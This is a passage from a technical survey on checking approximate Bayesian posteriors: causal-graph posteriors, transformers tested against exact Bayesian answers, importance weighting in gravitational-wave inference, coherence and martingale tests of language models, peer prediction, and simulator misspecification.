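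*SVI-DAG* (2026) still reports expected SHD, and adds a Brier score for the probability of each arrow. The Brier score is proper for individual arrows, but it doesn't measure how they are related. Suppose the exact posterior for the bearing is split evenly between the two directions. A model that gives each arrow a probability of 0.5, but treats the arrows as independent, would get the same Brier score as the exact posterior. Yet it would give a probability of 0.25 to no arrow, and 0.25 to arrows in both directions, which the engineer has ruled out.

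Annadani and colleagues could detect this sort of error because they had the exact posterior for small graphs. They measured how far each approximation was from it using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For the bearing, the model with independent arrows is 0.54 from the exact posterior. In their experiments, a network that chose each arrow in turn, taking earlier choices into account, came much closer to the exact posterior than one that treated arrows as independent.

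When the exact posterior cannot be computed, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues suggest judging a method by a task with a well-defined answer, such as estimating the effect of an intervention. Another option is to use the method to choose experiments until the data leave little uncertainty, and then apply the standard metrics. Both tests are useful, but the second does not test how the method handles the initial uncertainty.

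### Small networks and exact forecasts

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tests whether neural networks can learn to match an exact posterior at all. It uses "Bayesian wind tunnels", which are invented problems whose posterior has an exact formula and which have far too many possible answers for a network to memorize.

In one small problem, each sequence uses a new random bijection on 20 symbols, a rule that never sends two symbols to the same symbol. The network sees some inputs with their outputs and has to predict the output for a new input. The exact forecast gives equal probability to every output that hasn't appeared yet. In another problem, a system moves at random among five hidden states, and the network sees only the symbols the system emits.

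Agarwal and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, with about 2.7 million parameters. They compared the entropy of the network's forecast with the entropy of the exact one. For scale, a forecast of 16 equally likely outputs has an entropy of 4 bits. The average error was 0.003 bits for the bijections. For the hidden states, it was below 0.0001 bits on sequences of the training length and about 0.03 bits on sequences two and a half times as long.

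Two forecasts can have the same entropy and still disagree, as when one gives A 0.9 and B 0.1 and the other gives A 0.1 and B 0.9. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averaged less than 0.001 nats in both problems. They limit their claim to ruling out possibilities and tracking a changing state, and say they have not shown general Bayesian model selection, which means inferring what kind of rule produced the data.

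### Rotations against all bijections

Inferring the kind of rule is closer to comparing theories. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) test this kind of inference in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, using the integers from 0 to 15. A program chooses between two classes of rule with equal probability. One class contains the 16 rotations, which add a fixed number c and wrap around from 15 to 0. The other contains all 16! ≈ 2 × 10¹³ bijections. The program then draws a rule at random from the chosen class and shows the network a series of different inputs with their outputs.

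Suppose the first k pairs are all consistent with the same shift c. If the program chose the rotations, the probability of seeing those outputs is 1/16, because the first pair determines c and c determines the rest. If it chose from all bijections, the first output has probability 1/16, the second 1/15, the third 1/14, and so on. The prior odds are even, so the posterior odds equal the ratio of these probabilities:

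| Consistent pairs | Probability of the outputs under rotations | Probability under all bijections | Odds for rotations | Posterior probability of rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/240 | 15 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1/3,360 | 210 | 0.995 |

The prior gives the classes equal probability, so the preference for the smaller class here comes from the evidence. Rotations make a definite prediction about the second pair, and their probability rises when that prediction is correct. A single pair that breaks the pattern reduces their probability to zero.

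The example also shows that a probability can match the posterior and still favor the wrong hypothesis. Among sequences whose first two pairs share a shift, one in 16 comes from the class of all bijections and has the shared shift only by coincidence. For those sequences, a network that gives rotations a probability of 0.938 favors the wrong class, but that is the correct probability given the evidence. A network that gives 0.2 is in error, even though its output is closer to the truth.

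Dalal and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.8 million parameters to predict the next output, without ever asking it which class the rule came from. They inferred the probability it assigned to rotations from its forecasts. The average error was 0.04 for that probability and 0.12 bits for the forecast's entropy. When a pair contradicted the rotation, the model's uncertainty jumped immediately, as it should.

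### When the symbols change their meaning

The same network failed when the researchers replaced the integers with arbitrary symbols and shuffled their meanings for every sequence, so that a symbol might stand for 3 in one sequence and 11 in the next. Each sequence began with a header giving the order of the symbols, so the network still had all the information it needed to recognize a rotation. Renaming the symbols doesn't change the exact posterior, but the network's average error in the probability of rotations rose to 0.92.

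The researchers also ran the test with other classes of rule. An involution puts the symbols into pairs and swaps each pair, so if 3 goes to 9, then 9 goes to 3. A 3-cycle rule puts them into groups of three and moves each symbol to the next in its group. The table gives the average entropy error in bits.

| Classes compared | Integers | Symbols renamed in every sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and all bijections | 0.12 | 1.28 |
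| Multiplication by a fixed number and all bijections | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Polynomials of degree 1 to 5 and all bijections | 1.05 to 1.42 | Not reported |
| Involutions and all bijections | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Involutions and 3-cycles | 0.077 | 0.076 |

Renaming makes no difference to involutions or 3-cycles because recognizing them takes no arithmetic. The network only has to detect that the current input appeared earlier as an output and look up the input that produced it. When the two classes are involutions and all bijections, two ordinary pairs raise the exact probability of an involution from 0.50 to only 0.55. If the third pair then reverses one of them, the probability rises to 0.95. With renamed symbols, the network's class probability differed from the exact value by 0.003 on average.

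The average error in the class probability was even lower, about 0.001, for involutions against 3-cycles. Neither of these classes contains the other, so the network can't succeed by favoring the more restricted class until something contradicts it. But one reversed pair rules out 3-cycles, and a pair that fails to reverse rules out involutions. The exact posterior is therefore always 0 or 1 after the first such test, which makes this experiment a weaker check on intermediate probabilities.

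Larger networks did not fix the failure with renamed rotations. Networks with 25, 152 and 316 million parameters had entropy errors of 1.20, 1.19 and 1.17 bits. Training the 25-million-parameter network for 500,000 steps instead of 150,000 did not help either. With ordinary integers, the error fell to 0.008 bits at 25 million parameters and 0.005 at 152 million.

Further experiments narrowed down the cause. When the symbols were arbitrary but kept the same meanings throughout, the error was only 0.009 bits, so arbitrary symbols weren't the problem. A network trained only to translate symbols into integers using the header soon reached 100% accuracy. But when the task was to translate a symbol, add a number, and give the symbol for the result, a network got only 18.6% right, against 6.25% for guessing. It seems that the networks could learn to read the header and to do the arithmetic, but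 mostly failed to learn to combine them.

The network did not learn polynomials, even with ordinary integers. It learned nothing about the simplest ones, which have the form ax + b and add one multiplication to a rotation, and a network nine times as large did no better. Dalal and colleagues don't claim that such rules are impossible to learn. The rotation network made no progress for 80,000 steps before it suddenly succeeded, and they did not try training longer on polynomials or using the gradual training schedule that had sped up learning for rotations.

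An examiner who tested only rotations of integers would have concluded that the network could weigh a small class of rules against a large one. Testing the renamed version too would have shown how narrow that ability was. Renaming adds little work to any test of this kind because the examiner can reuse the exact posterior.

### The gap for language models

Dalal and colleagues also gave the involution problem to five general-purpose language models, as lines of text such as "f(3) = 9" followed by a question about another input. All five models' predictions became more certain as evidence accumulated, and their implied class probabilities moved in the right direction. GPT-4o's entropy error was 0.60 bits, about 55 times that of the small network trained for the task.

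The researchers stress that this ratio is only a rough indication. They could read the small network's full forecast, and they tested the network on the same kind of sequences it was trained on. For the OpenAI models, they had probabilities for only the five most likely continuations and spread the remaining probability evenly over the others. For Claude and Gemini, they estimated each forecast from 20 sampled answers. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may be different for current ones.

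Another problem is that the prompt said f was a bijection but didn't say that a coin toss had given involutions a prior probability of 0.5. Only about one bijection in ten million is an involution of this kind, so a model that took the prompt literally and considered all bijections equally likely should still think an involution very improbable after one reversed pair. Its forecast would be correct for that prior but far from the researchers' exact posterior. The 55-fold gap therefore mixes errors in reasoning with a difference in priors, and a fairer test would state the prior in the prompt.

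The results also show that a low entropy error does not guarantee accurate class probabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest entropy error of the five models, at 0.55 bits, but the largest average error in the class probability, at 0.50. GPT-4o had the smallest class error, at 0.18.

### Working back from a forecast to a hidden probability

None of the networks in these experiments ever stated a probability for a class. The researchers worked it out from the forecasts. Suppose a network has seen two pairs with the same shift and gives a probability of 0.942 to the output that a rotation would produce next. Under rotations, that output is certain. Under all bijections, it is one of 14 unused outputs, so its probability is 1/14. If the network's probability for rotations is w, its forecast should be

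w × 1 + (1 − w) × 1/14.

Setting this equal to 0.942 gives w ≈ 0.938, the exact posterior.

More generally, if one class gives the next output a probability of f₁, the other gives it f₂, and the network forecasts f, then

w = (f − f₂) / (f₁ − f₂).

This works for rotations because the two classes make very different predictions, so the forecast depends heavily on w. For the bearing's log, the formula becomes 0/0 because f₁ and f₂ are equal.

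Even when the hypotheses are identifiable, a small error in the forecast can greatly change the inferred w. In the involution example, suppose the next input after two ordinary pairs is a symbol that hasn't appeared before. An involution could send it to any of 11 symbols, and a bijection to any of 14, so f₁ is 1/11 and f₂ is 1/14. These differ by less than 0.02, so an error of 0.01 in the forecast would change w by about 0.5. Dalal and colleagues avoid such cases by calculating class probabilities only where the input has already appeared as an output. These inputs come at regular points in each sequence, and the researchers say that varying the order would rule out the network's relying on position.

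The inferred number also describes the network's forecasts. A network can predict outputs as if it gave rotations a probability of 0.938 without being able to answer a question about rotations, because training rewarded it for forecasting outputs well and never required it to report the class.

In one of the experiments on language models, GPT-4o's stated answers were worse than its next-token forecasts, which suggests that this gap can matter. Its next-token probabilities favored the correct output 21.4% of the time over all the positions tested, and put 98.7% on the correct output at the positions where the evidence for an involution was strong. When asked to reason step by step and state its answer, GPT-4o was right only 9% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its written reasoning identified f as a bijection but missed the involution. This was a single prompt with a small sample,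 and the question was about the next output, not the class.

Asking the model about the class directly would be a simple extension. The examiner could describe the two classes and the coin toss, show two pairs with the same shift, and ask for the probability that the program chose the rotations. The examiner could then compare the model's answer with the exact posterior, 0.938, and with the number inferred from the model's forecasts. For the bearing, asking directly is the only option, because no such number can be inferred from the forecasts.

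## Checks on a real case that need no label

For most real questions, nobody can look up the hidden answer or calculate the exact posterior. But if the prior and the likelihood are explicit, an examiner can still test a reported posterior on the case at hand. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood is often easy for a single hypothesis, even though summing that product over every hypothesis may be impossible.

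### Weighting the model's own draws

With x for the data and θ for the hidden value, as before, rearranging Bayes' rule gives

p(x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(θ | x).

The overall probability of the data, p(x), doesn't depend on θ, so the ratio on the right must be the same for every hidden value. After the factory alarm, it is 0.08/0.31 for "faulty" and 0.18/0.69 for "working", both 0.26. If a model reports a 0.60 chance of a fault, the ratios are 0.13 and 0.45. Because they differ, the examiner can tell that 0.60 is wrong without knowing that the right answer is 0.31.

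Importance sampling uses the same ratios to correct the report. The examiner takes draws from the model's posterior q(θ | x) and gives each one the weight

w = p(x | θ) p(θ) / q(θ | x).

Of 1,000 draws from the model that reports 0.60, about 600 are "faulty" and 400 are "working". The faulty draws have a total weight of 80 and the working draws have a total weight of 180, so the faulty draws' share of the weight is 80/260 ≈ 0.31, which is the exact posterior.

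The weights also show how bad the original report was. The effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

and dividing it by the number of draws gives the sample efficiency. Equal weights give an efficiency of 100%. In this example the 1,000 draws are worth about 737 draws from the exact posterior, so the efficiency is 74%. The classifier test described earlier has to learn from simulated cases that resemble the real one, but this calculation needs only the real data.

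The check can miss serious errors because it examines only hypotheses that the model proposes. In the earlier example, the thrown ball could have reached 13 meters from a low angle or a high one. If each range of angles has half the exact posterior, and a network draws only low angles, in the right proportions to one another, then its weights are all equal and its efficiency is 100%, although it has missed half the posterior.

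If the network gives the high range a probability of 0.001 instead of 0, the true efficiency is about 0.4%. But 100 draws have a 90% chance of including no high angle, in which case the network will seem perfect. With 10,000 draws, the examiner would almost certainly find the problem.

### Forty-two pairs of black holes

*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022) applied this check to real signals from merging black holes. Nobody can observe the black holes' masses and spins directly, but physicists can calculate how probable a recorded signal is for any masses and spins. The researchers trained a network called DINGO on simulated signals, took 100,000 draws from its posterior for each real event, and weighted them.

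They analyzed 42 events with two models of the gravitational wave. The median efficiency was 10.9% with the first and 4.4% with the second, so a typical event still had thousands of effective draws. With the second model, standard sampling methods would have taken several months per event, while the network and the weighting together took about 10 hours.

On one event, the network's results differed noticeably from a standard sampler's. The largest difference for any single quantity was 0.053 nats, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After weighting, the largest difference was 0.002 nats, roughly the level at which researchers in the field consider two results indistinguishable.

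Low efficiency usually marked a case that needed attention. When Dax and colleagues gave the network a burst of detector noise with no signal, the efficiency fell to about 0.001%, or one effective draw in 100,000. It was about 0.01% for signals they had altered to mislead the network. Several real events with low efficiency had known data problems.

The weights also showed a fault that the tests on simulated cases can miss. The network often returned the prior for the phase of the wave, much like the model that gives every machine a 0.10 chance of being faulty. Such an answer would pass a rank test of the phase alone. But it greatly reduced the efficiency here, because the phase is closely tied to the other quantities, so the researchers had to calculate the phase in a separate step, using the likelihood.

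Dax and colleagues looked for missed regions by comparing their estimate of p(x) with one from a different method. A network that misses half the posterior underestimates p(x) by half, so a method that also found the missing half would give a larger estimate. For the event just described, they started a second round of weighting from a standard sampler's output and got almost exactly the same estimate. They acknowledge that the two estimates are not fully independent.

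Training gives some protection too, because the log loss becomes infinite if a network rules out a hidden value that occurs. Training therefore tends to favor posteriors that are too broad over ones that leave out possible values, but it doesn't guarantee full coverage. *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which weights draws of 21 quantities at once, still states that the proposal must cover the whole posterior. High efficiency is also hard to maintain as one network handles more varied data. *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (2025) reports raising the median efficiency from 1.4% to 4.2%.

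### Bounds from two directions, and slopes

Bidirectional Monte Carlo bounds log p(x) from below and above. A sampler that moves gradually from the prior to the posterior produces an estimate of p(x) that is right on average. The logarithm of such a noisy estimate is too low on average, which gives the lower bound. Running the sampler backward, from an exact draw from the posterior to the prior, gives the upper bound. According to *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015), once the two bounds agree to within about 1 nat, the estimate is very unlikely to be wrong by more than a few nats. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) extends the method to bound how far a sampler's output is from the exact posterior, on average over runs.

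The backward run needs an exact draw from the posterior. For a simulated dataset, the hidden state that generated the data is such a draw. Real datasets don't include one, so the bounds certify the sampler only on simulated data. Grosse and colleagues offer a protocol for checking whether those simulations are relevant to a real dataset.

A kernel Stein discrepancy can check a posterior sample using the real dataset. It uses the slope of the log posterior density, which doesn't depend on p(x) because dividing a density by p(x) only shifts its logarithm by a constant. Certain functions built from this slope average to zero over draws from the exact posterior, and the discrepancy measures how far their averages over the sample are from zero.

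But slopes contain almost no information about how probability divides between distant regions. If the exact posterior gives low angles 0.7 and high angles 0.3, and a model gives each 0.5, both have the same slopes within each range. In *Kernel Stein Discrepancy thinning* (2023), a method that used this measure to choose 300 points out of 3,000 returned the separate clusters in the wrong proportions. *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (2022) varied the share of one cluster and found that one version of the measure stopped responding once the share passed 0.3, while another kept responding. *Correcting Mode Proportion Bias in Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2025) proposes a weighted version to correct this. *Kernelized Complete Conditional Stein Discrepancy* (2019) notes that kernel-based measures can also shrink toward zero as the number of quantities grows, even when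 the distributions differ.

This weakness matters for comparing theories, because rival theories often correspond to separate regions and the user wants to know the proportions. Importance weights do reveal wrong proportions. Draws from the model that splits the angles evenly would have relative weights of 1.4 and 0.6.

### Training on real data without answers

Researchers also train networks to keep the ratio constant. A self-consistency loss evaluates

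log p(x | θ) + log p(θ) − log q(θ | x)

at several hidden values and penalizes the variance of the results. The true θ appears nowhere in it, so x can be a real dataset whose hidden value nobody knows.

*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the likelihood is known, only the exact posterior minimizes the self-consistency loss. The paper first tests the loss on a problem with ten unknown averages and a posterior that can be calculated. A network trained only on simulations failed completely once the data moved two units from the center of the training data, putting nearly all its probability on wrong answers. Adding the self-consistency loss on 32 unlabeled observations kept the posterior accurate well beyond that distance, and even four observations clearly helped.

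Their real example was air travel from 15 European countries to the United States between 2004 and 2019. They trained the network on 1,024 simulated datasets and unlabeled data from eight of the countries, then compared its posteriors with those from Stan, a standard sampling program. The network was highly inaccurate for many countries without the extra loss, but with it the posteriors closely matched Stan's for all but one country.

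In these experiments, the researchers drew the hidden values for the loss from the network's current posterior. Most of these draws fall where the network already assigns high probability, so they could also miss a region the network had missed. The researchers mention the prior as another natural choice, and draws from it would reach more of the missed regions.

*Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) applies the idea to probabilities for whole models, which is closer to asking which causal theory is true. It reports two studies on synthetic data and two on real data. A network can estimate each model's probability directly, or estimate the posterior for each model's parameters and calculate p(x) from that. The second approach was consistently more accurate. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses the loss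 on unlabeled real data to keep training a network as new data arrive.

All this depends on knowing the likelihood. Mishra and colleagues point out that if a network has to learn both the posterior and the likelihood, a badly wrong pair can satisfy the identity. A network could give every machine a 0.10 chance of being faulty and treat the alarm as equally likely in both states. The ratio is then constant, so the loss is zero even though the network has learned nothing. In practice, the researchers combine self-consistency with another loss, which helped even when the network had to learn the likelihood.

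### Answers that have to fit together

A general-purpose language model is in a similar position. An examiner can ask it how probable the data would be under each theory, but the answer is another number from the same model and isn't calculated from a formula. The examiner can therefore only check coherence, which means whether the model's probabilities agree with one another.

Suppose a model reports a 0.05 chance of a fault after one alarm. If it accepts the stated alarm rates and treats repeated alarms as independent given the state of the machine, its probability of another alarm should be

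0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23.

By the law of total probability, the probability of an event is the average of its probability in each possible hidden state, weighted by the probability of that state. The exact posterior of 0.31 for the fault therefore implies a probability of 0.38 for another alarm. If a model reports 0.05 for the fault and 0.38 for another alarm, its probabilities are inconsistent.

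An examiner can observe whether a second alarm sounds, so coherence links the model's probability for the hidden fault to a forecast the examiner can score. If the prior of 0.10 is right, a second test would sound the alarm for about 38% of machines that have already had one alarm. A coherent model that uses the stated alarm rates and forecasts 0.38 must give the fault a probability of 0.31. The bearing's log doesn't allow this check, because both causal directions imply the same readings.

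*Latent Coherence* tests this law on seven recent language models. In one of its problems, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and each source has a track record that suggests whether it is careful or careless. Separate conversations ask for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a particular source is careful, and the probability of closure if that source is careful or careless. The exact answers are 0.307, 0.258, 0.114 and 0.374, and they fit together:

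0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

The study measures, in log-odds, the gap between the probability a model gives directly and the one its other replies imply. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The study also asks some questions in three wordings to see which gaps persist when the wording changes.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error when the gap is at most 0.1 | Average error when the gap is above 0.5 |
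|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.56 (2 cases) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.65 (4 cases) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 1.68 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

The persistent gap gives large discrepancies more weight than the average gap does, so it can be larger. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's comes mostly from sensitivity to wording, and averaging several answers would reduce it. Gemini's inconsistencies mostly persist when the wording changes.

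When the problem stated every number and had a simple structure, all seven models were nearly coherent. The largest gaps came when the evidence was given in words ("usually", "most sources are careful") and the claim combined several linked parts. Haiku's average gap on those problems was 0.80. Longer reasoning didn't reduce the gaps.

A large gap is a useful warning, since answers with gaps above 0.5 had two to five times the error of coherent ones. Some of this extra error follows from arithmetic, because if two ways of getting the same probability disagree, at least one must be wrong. The gap doesn't show which answer to trust. In Gemini's incoherent cases, the answer implied by its other replies was usually closer to the truth, while in Haiku's, the direct answer was usually closer.

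The coherent answers still had average errors between 0.21 and 0.41 in log-odds. Some of the error on the verbal problems reflects how a model translates a word like "usually" into a number, but a small gap still doesn't mean a small error.

### Beliefs that move in a predictable direction

Coherence also limits how a probability should change over time. After the first alarm, the exact probability of a fault is 0.31. A second test has a 0.38 chance of sounding the alarm, which would raise the probability to 0.64, and a 0.62 chance of silence, which would lower it to 0.10. The average is

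0.38 × 0.64 + 0.62 × 0.10 ≈ 0.31,

the same as before the test. Statisticians call this the martingale property. The expected future belief equals the present belief, because someone who expected to become more confident should already be more confident.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, describe a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. The invented patients add no information, so inventing some of them should not, on average, change the forecast for the next one. The paper looked for violations of this rule in models of that time.

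Falck and colleagues gave models sequences of random zeros and ones, or of random numbers, and had them continue the sequences. After 50 zeros and ones, most models stayed within the range of a reference Bayesian model for the next 25 symbols, though GPT-4 often did not. Over 100 symbols, more models drifted out of range. With bell-shaped random numbers, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on a simple medical example in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that these models were not doing Bayesian inference from the examples in the prompt. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) continues this work by testing a model's actual predictive distributions as the model reads its own output.

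*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests the property on ordinary questions. The researchers record a model's belief before and after a step of reasoning, then fit a line that uses the starting belief to predict the change. The score is the slope of that line. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.10, two beliefs that start 0.5 apart are 0.55 apart on average after one step.

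The experiment covered six models, three kinds of instructions and three kinds of questions: forecasts of events, disputed opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for paper decisions and 0.10 for opinions. The three exceptions were all paper decisions with instructions to hold on to the first view.

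A positive slope could be harmless if a model's first answers are too cautious. Reasoning should then push them toward 0 or 1 and improve the model's accuracy. The results for forecasts count against this explanation, because combinations with larger slopes had worse Brier scores. He et al. did not show the same relation for papers, and nobody can check it for opinions.

Another difficulty is that a second language model had to read each belief off the text. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that errors in these readings bias the slope. If the reading of the starting belief is too high by chance, the next change will look too low. Suppose true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and each reading has an independent error of 0.05. A true slope of about 0.06 would then look like zero. Independent errors would make the slopes that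 He and colleagues found too small.

When real evidence arrives between two answers, the average change can be nonzero even if the reasoning is coherent. For example, an engineer might apply Bayes' rule perfectly with a prior of 0.10 in the factory where only one machine in a hundred is faulty. One alarm test will lower the engineer's belief to 0.085 on average. The engineer doesn't expect this fall, but anyone who knows the true rate can predict it. The average change in real cases therefore depends on how well the prior matches the true rate, as well as on whether the reasoning is sound.

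### A coherent model with another prior

The exact posterior satisfies every rule of probability, so if a model's answers contradict one another, at least one of them must differ from the exact posterior. But answers can be consistent with one another and still differ from it.

Consider a model that ignores the stated prior of 0.10 and starts from 0.013, but otherwise applies Bayes' rule perfectly:

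| | Exact answer | The model with another prior |
|---|---|---|
| Fault, before any test | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| Alarm on the first test | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Fault, after an alarm | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Fault, after silence | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Another alarm, after an alarm | 0.38 | 0.23 |

The model's probability of a fault after an alarm is 0.26 too low, even though each column is coherent. Its answers satisfy the law of total probability, its expected belief after a test equals its belief before the test, and rewording the questions doesn't change its answers.

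A model can pass these checks without reasoning by answering 0.5 to every yes-or-no question, because its averages over hidden states are then always 0.5 and its probabilities never change. *Latent Coherence* makes this easier to spot by using problems where the right answer changes with the hidden state and measuring errors against exact answers.

Comparing the first model's prior with the stated one would expose its error immediately, because the model's prior is 0.013 and the stated one is 0.10. For the machine, fixing the prior and the two alarm rates leaves only one coherent answer. A disputed causal theory gives an examiner few such fixed values, so a model can hold almost any view and still be coherent. Probes that search a network's internal activity for consistent answers have the same problem.

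### Scoring models against one another

When there is no answer key, answers can also be scored against those of other respondents. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Rewarding agreement alone would encourage people to give the popular answer even if they disagreed with it.

Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Suppose 100 inspectors listen to a machine. Thirty say it is faulty, but the group predicted, on average, that 20% would. In a simple version of the score, an answer scores the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. "Faulty" scores log(30/20) ≈ 0.41, and "working" scores log(70/80) ≈ −0.13, so the minority does better. An inspector who hears a fault should take this as a sign that others hear it too, and so expect the group to underestimate how many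 will say "faulty". Answering honestly therefore gives that inspector the best expected score. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

This argument assumes that there are many respondents who start from a common prior, update on their own impressions, and try to maximize the score. Even then, the score only gives people a reason to report what they believe, which may be false.

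*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) adapts a related method, peer prediction, to language models. One model, the source, answers a question. A second, the expert, tries to predict a third model's answer. The source earns credit if its answer improves the expert's prediction. The paper proposes the method for evaluating and training models that may be stronger than their supervisors, and reports that it resists deception.

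If the models share a mistake, the method can reward it, because the wrong answer predicts the other models' answers better than the correct one does. Suppose most models have learned from the same manual that a certain alarm is harmless, and 80% of them answer "working" for a machine that is faulty. The score is the change in the logarithm of the expert's probability for the target's answer. If the target answers "working", a source that also answered "working" scores 0.17, because its answer raised the expert's probability for "working" from 0.80 to 0.95. A source that correctly answered "faulty" scores −1.39, because its answer lowered that probability from 0.80 to 0.20.

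*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of language models and finds that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong. One pair, from different companies with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to agree more in their errors, so replacing weak models with stronger ones may not make a panel more independent.

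*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors limit voting. When models failed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went against it. Counting these shared errors required the correct answers. An examiner who saw the same agreement on a disputed causal theory could not tell whether it came from good evidence or a common mistake.

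## When the simulator does not match the world

A simulator can share a mistake with the model it tests, just as language models can share a mistake and agree on a wrong answer. Suppose whoever built the factory simulator assumed that the alarm goes off for 20% of working machines, but the real rate is 40%. Of 1,000 real machines, the alarm goes off for 80 of the 100 faulty ones and 360 of the 900 working ones, so a machine with an alarm has an 80/440 ≈ 0.18 chance of being faulty.

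A model that applies Bayes' rule to the stated rates gives a machine with an alarm a 0.31 probability of being faulty. This model passes every simulated test, and a model that reported the correct 0.18 would fail, because 31% of simulated machines with alarms are faulty. No other model has a lower expected log loss on the simulated machines.

This happens because the tests average over the simulator's own prior and likelihood. Training on simulated cases, as Deistler and colleagues describe it, also averages over them. Running more simulations gives a more precise estimate of that average but no information about the average over real pairs. The faithful model's expected log loss would be 0.314 nats on real machines, against 0.252 on simulated ones, but nobody could measure the 0.314 without opening machines.

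### A bad posterior and a bad calculation

A wrong simulator can cause two problems. The first is that the exact posterior is a poor guide to the world, as 0.31 is here.

More data can make this worse. If the real false-alarm rate is 0.6, fifty independent tests of a working machine would give about 30 alarms and 20 silences. The engineer assumes an alarm rate of 0.8 for faulty machines and 0.2 for working ones, so each alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by four and each silence divides them by four. The ten extra alarms therefore multiply the odds by about a million, and an engineer who started at 0.10 would become more than 99.99% sure that the working machine was faulty. At a real rate of 0.4, repeated tests would still lead the engineer to the truth, because 0.4 is closer to 0.2 than to 0.8.

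*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) warns that one should generally expect confident, incorrect predictions when the data are informative and the model is wrong. The error still has a clear meaning. According to *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026), standard sampling methods end up at the hidden value whose predictions are closest to the real process, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an alarm rate of 0.6, that value is "faulty".

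The other failure can occur when the real data lie outside the range a neural network was trained on. The network may not return even the assumed model's posterior, and Kühmichel and colleagues point out that its answer may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update. The machine example can't illustrate this failure, because alarms and silences both occur in training.

*Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (Cannon, Ward and Schmon, 2022) gives an example of both failures. Its simulator picks a hidden average, draws 100 readings around it with a standard deviation of 1, and gives the network only the mean and standard deviation of those readings. The exact posterior depends only on the mean, so a network could safely ignore the standard deviation. But in training, the standard deviation is almost always between 0.8 and 1.2. When the researchers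 added noise that raised it to about 2.2, three kinds of previously accurate network became highly inaccurate, each in a different way. The posteriors from two of them did not overlap at all.

The exact posterior would also be misleading here, but less so. It is centered in the right place but is too narrow, because it assumes less noise than there is. Its 95% interval would contain the true average about 62% of the time.

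### How much accuracy networks lose

Cannon and colleagues then measured the second failure separately. They used three problems for which they could sample the assumed model's posterior: the hidden average, a model of market volatility, and the SLCP problem. For each problem they generated 50 datasets and altered them to five degrees, starting with no change. In the market model, the alteration imitated a sudden burst of volatility. They checked how much of the assumed model's posterior fell inside each network's regions, so a network could score perfectly even though the simulator was wrong.

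As the mismatch grew, the networks generally became more overconfident, and separately trained copies disagreed more. On the volatility problem, no method worked well at every level of mismatch. Averaging several networks often helped, but not reliably. A training method that looks for parameter settings where small changes barely affect the loss helped some networks and harmed others.

An older method that doesn't use neural networks did surprisingly well on two of the problems. It ran 100,000 simulations and kept the 1% whose data looked most like the real data. It was conservative at every level on the hidden average, and only slightly overconfident at the highest level on SLCP. It did not stay conservative on the volatility problem.

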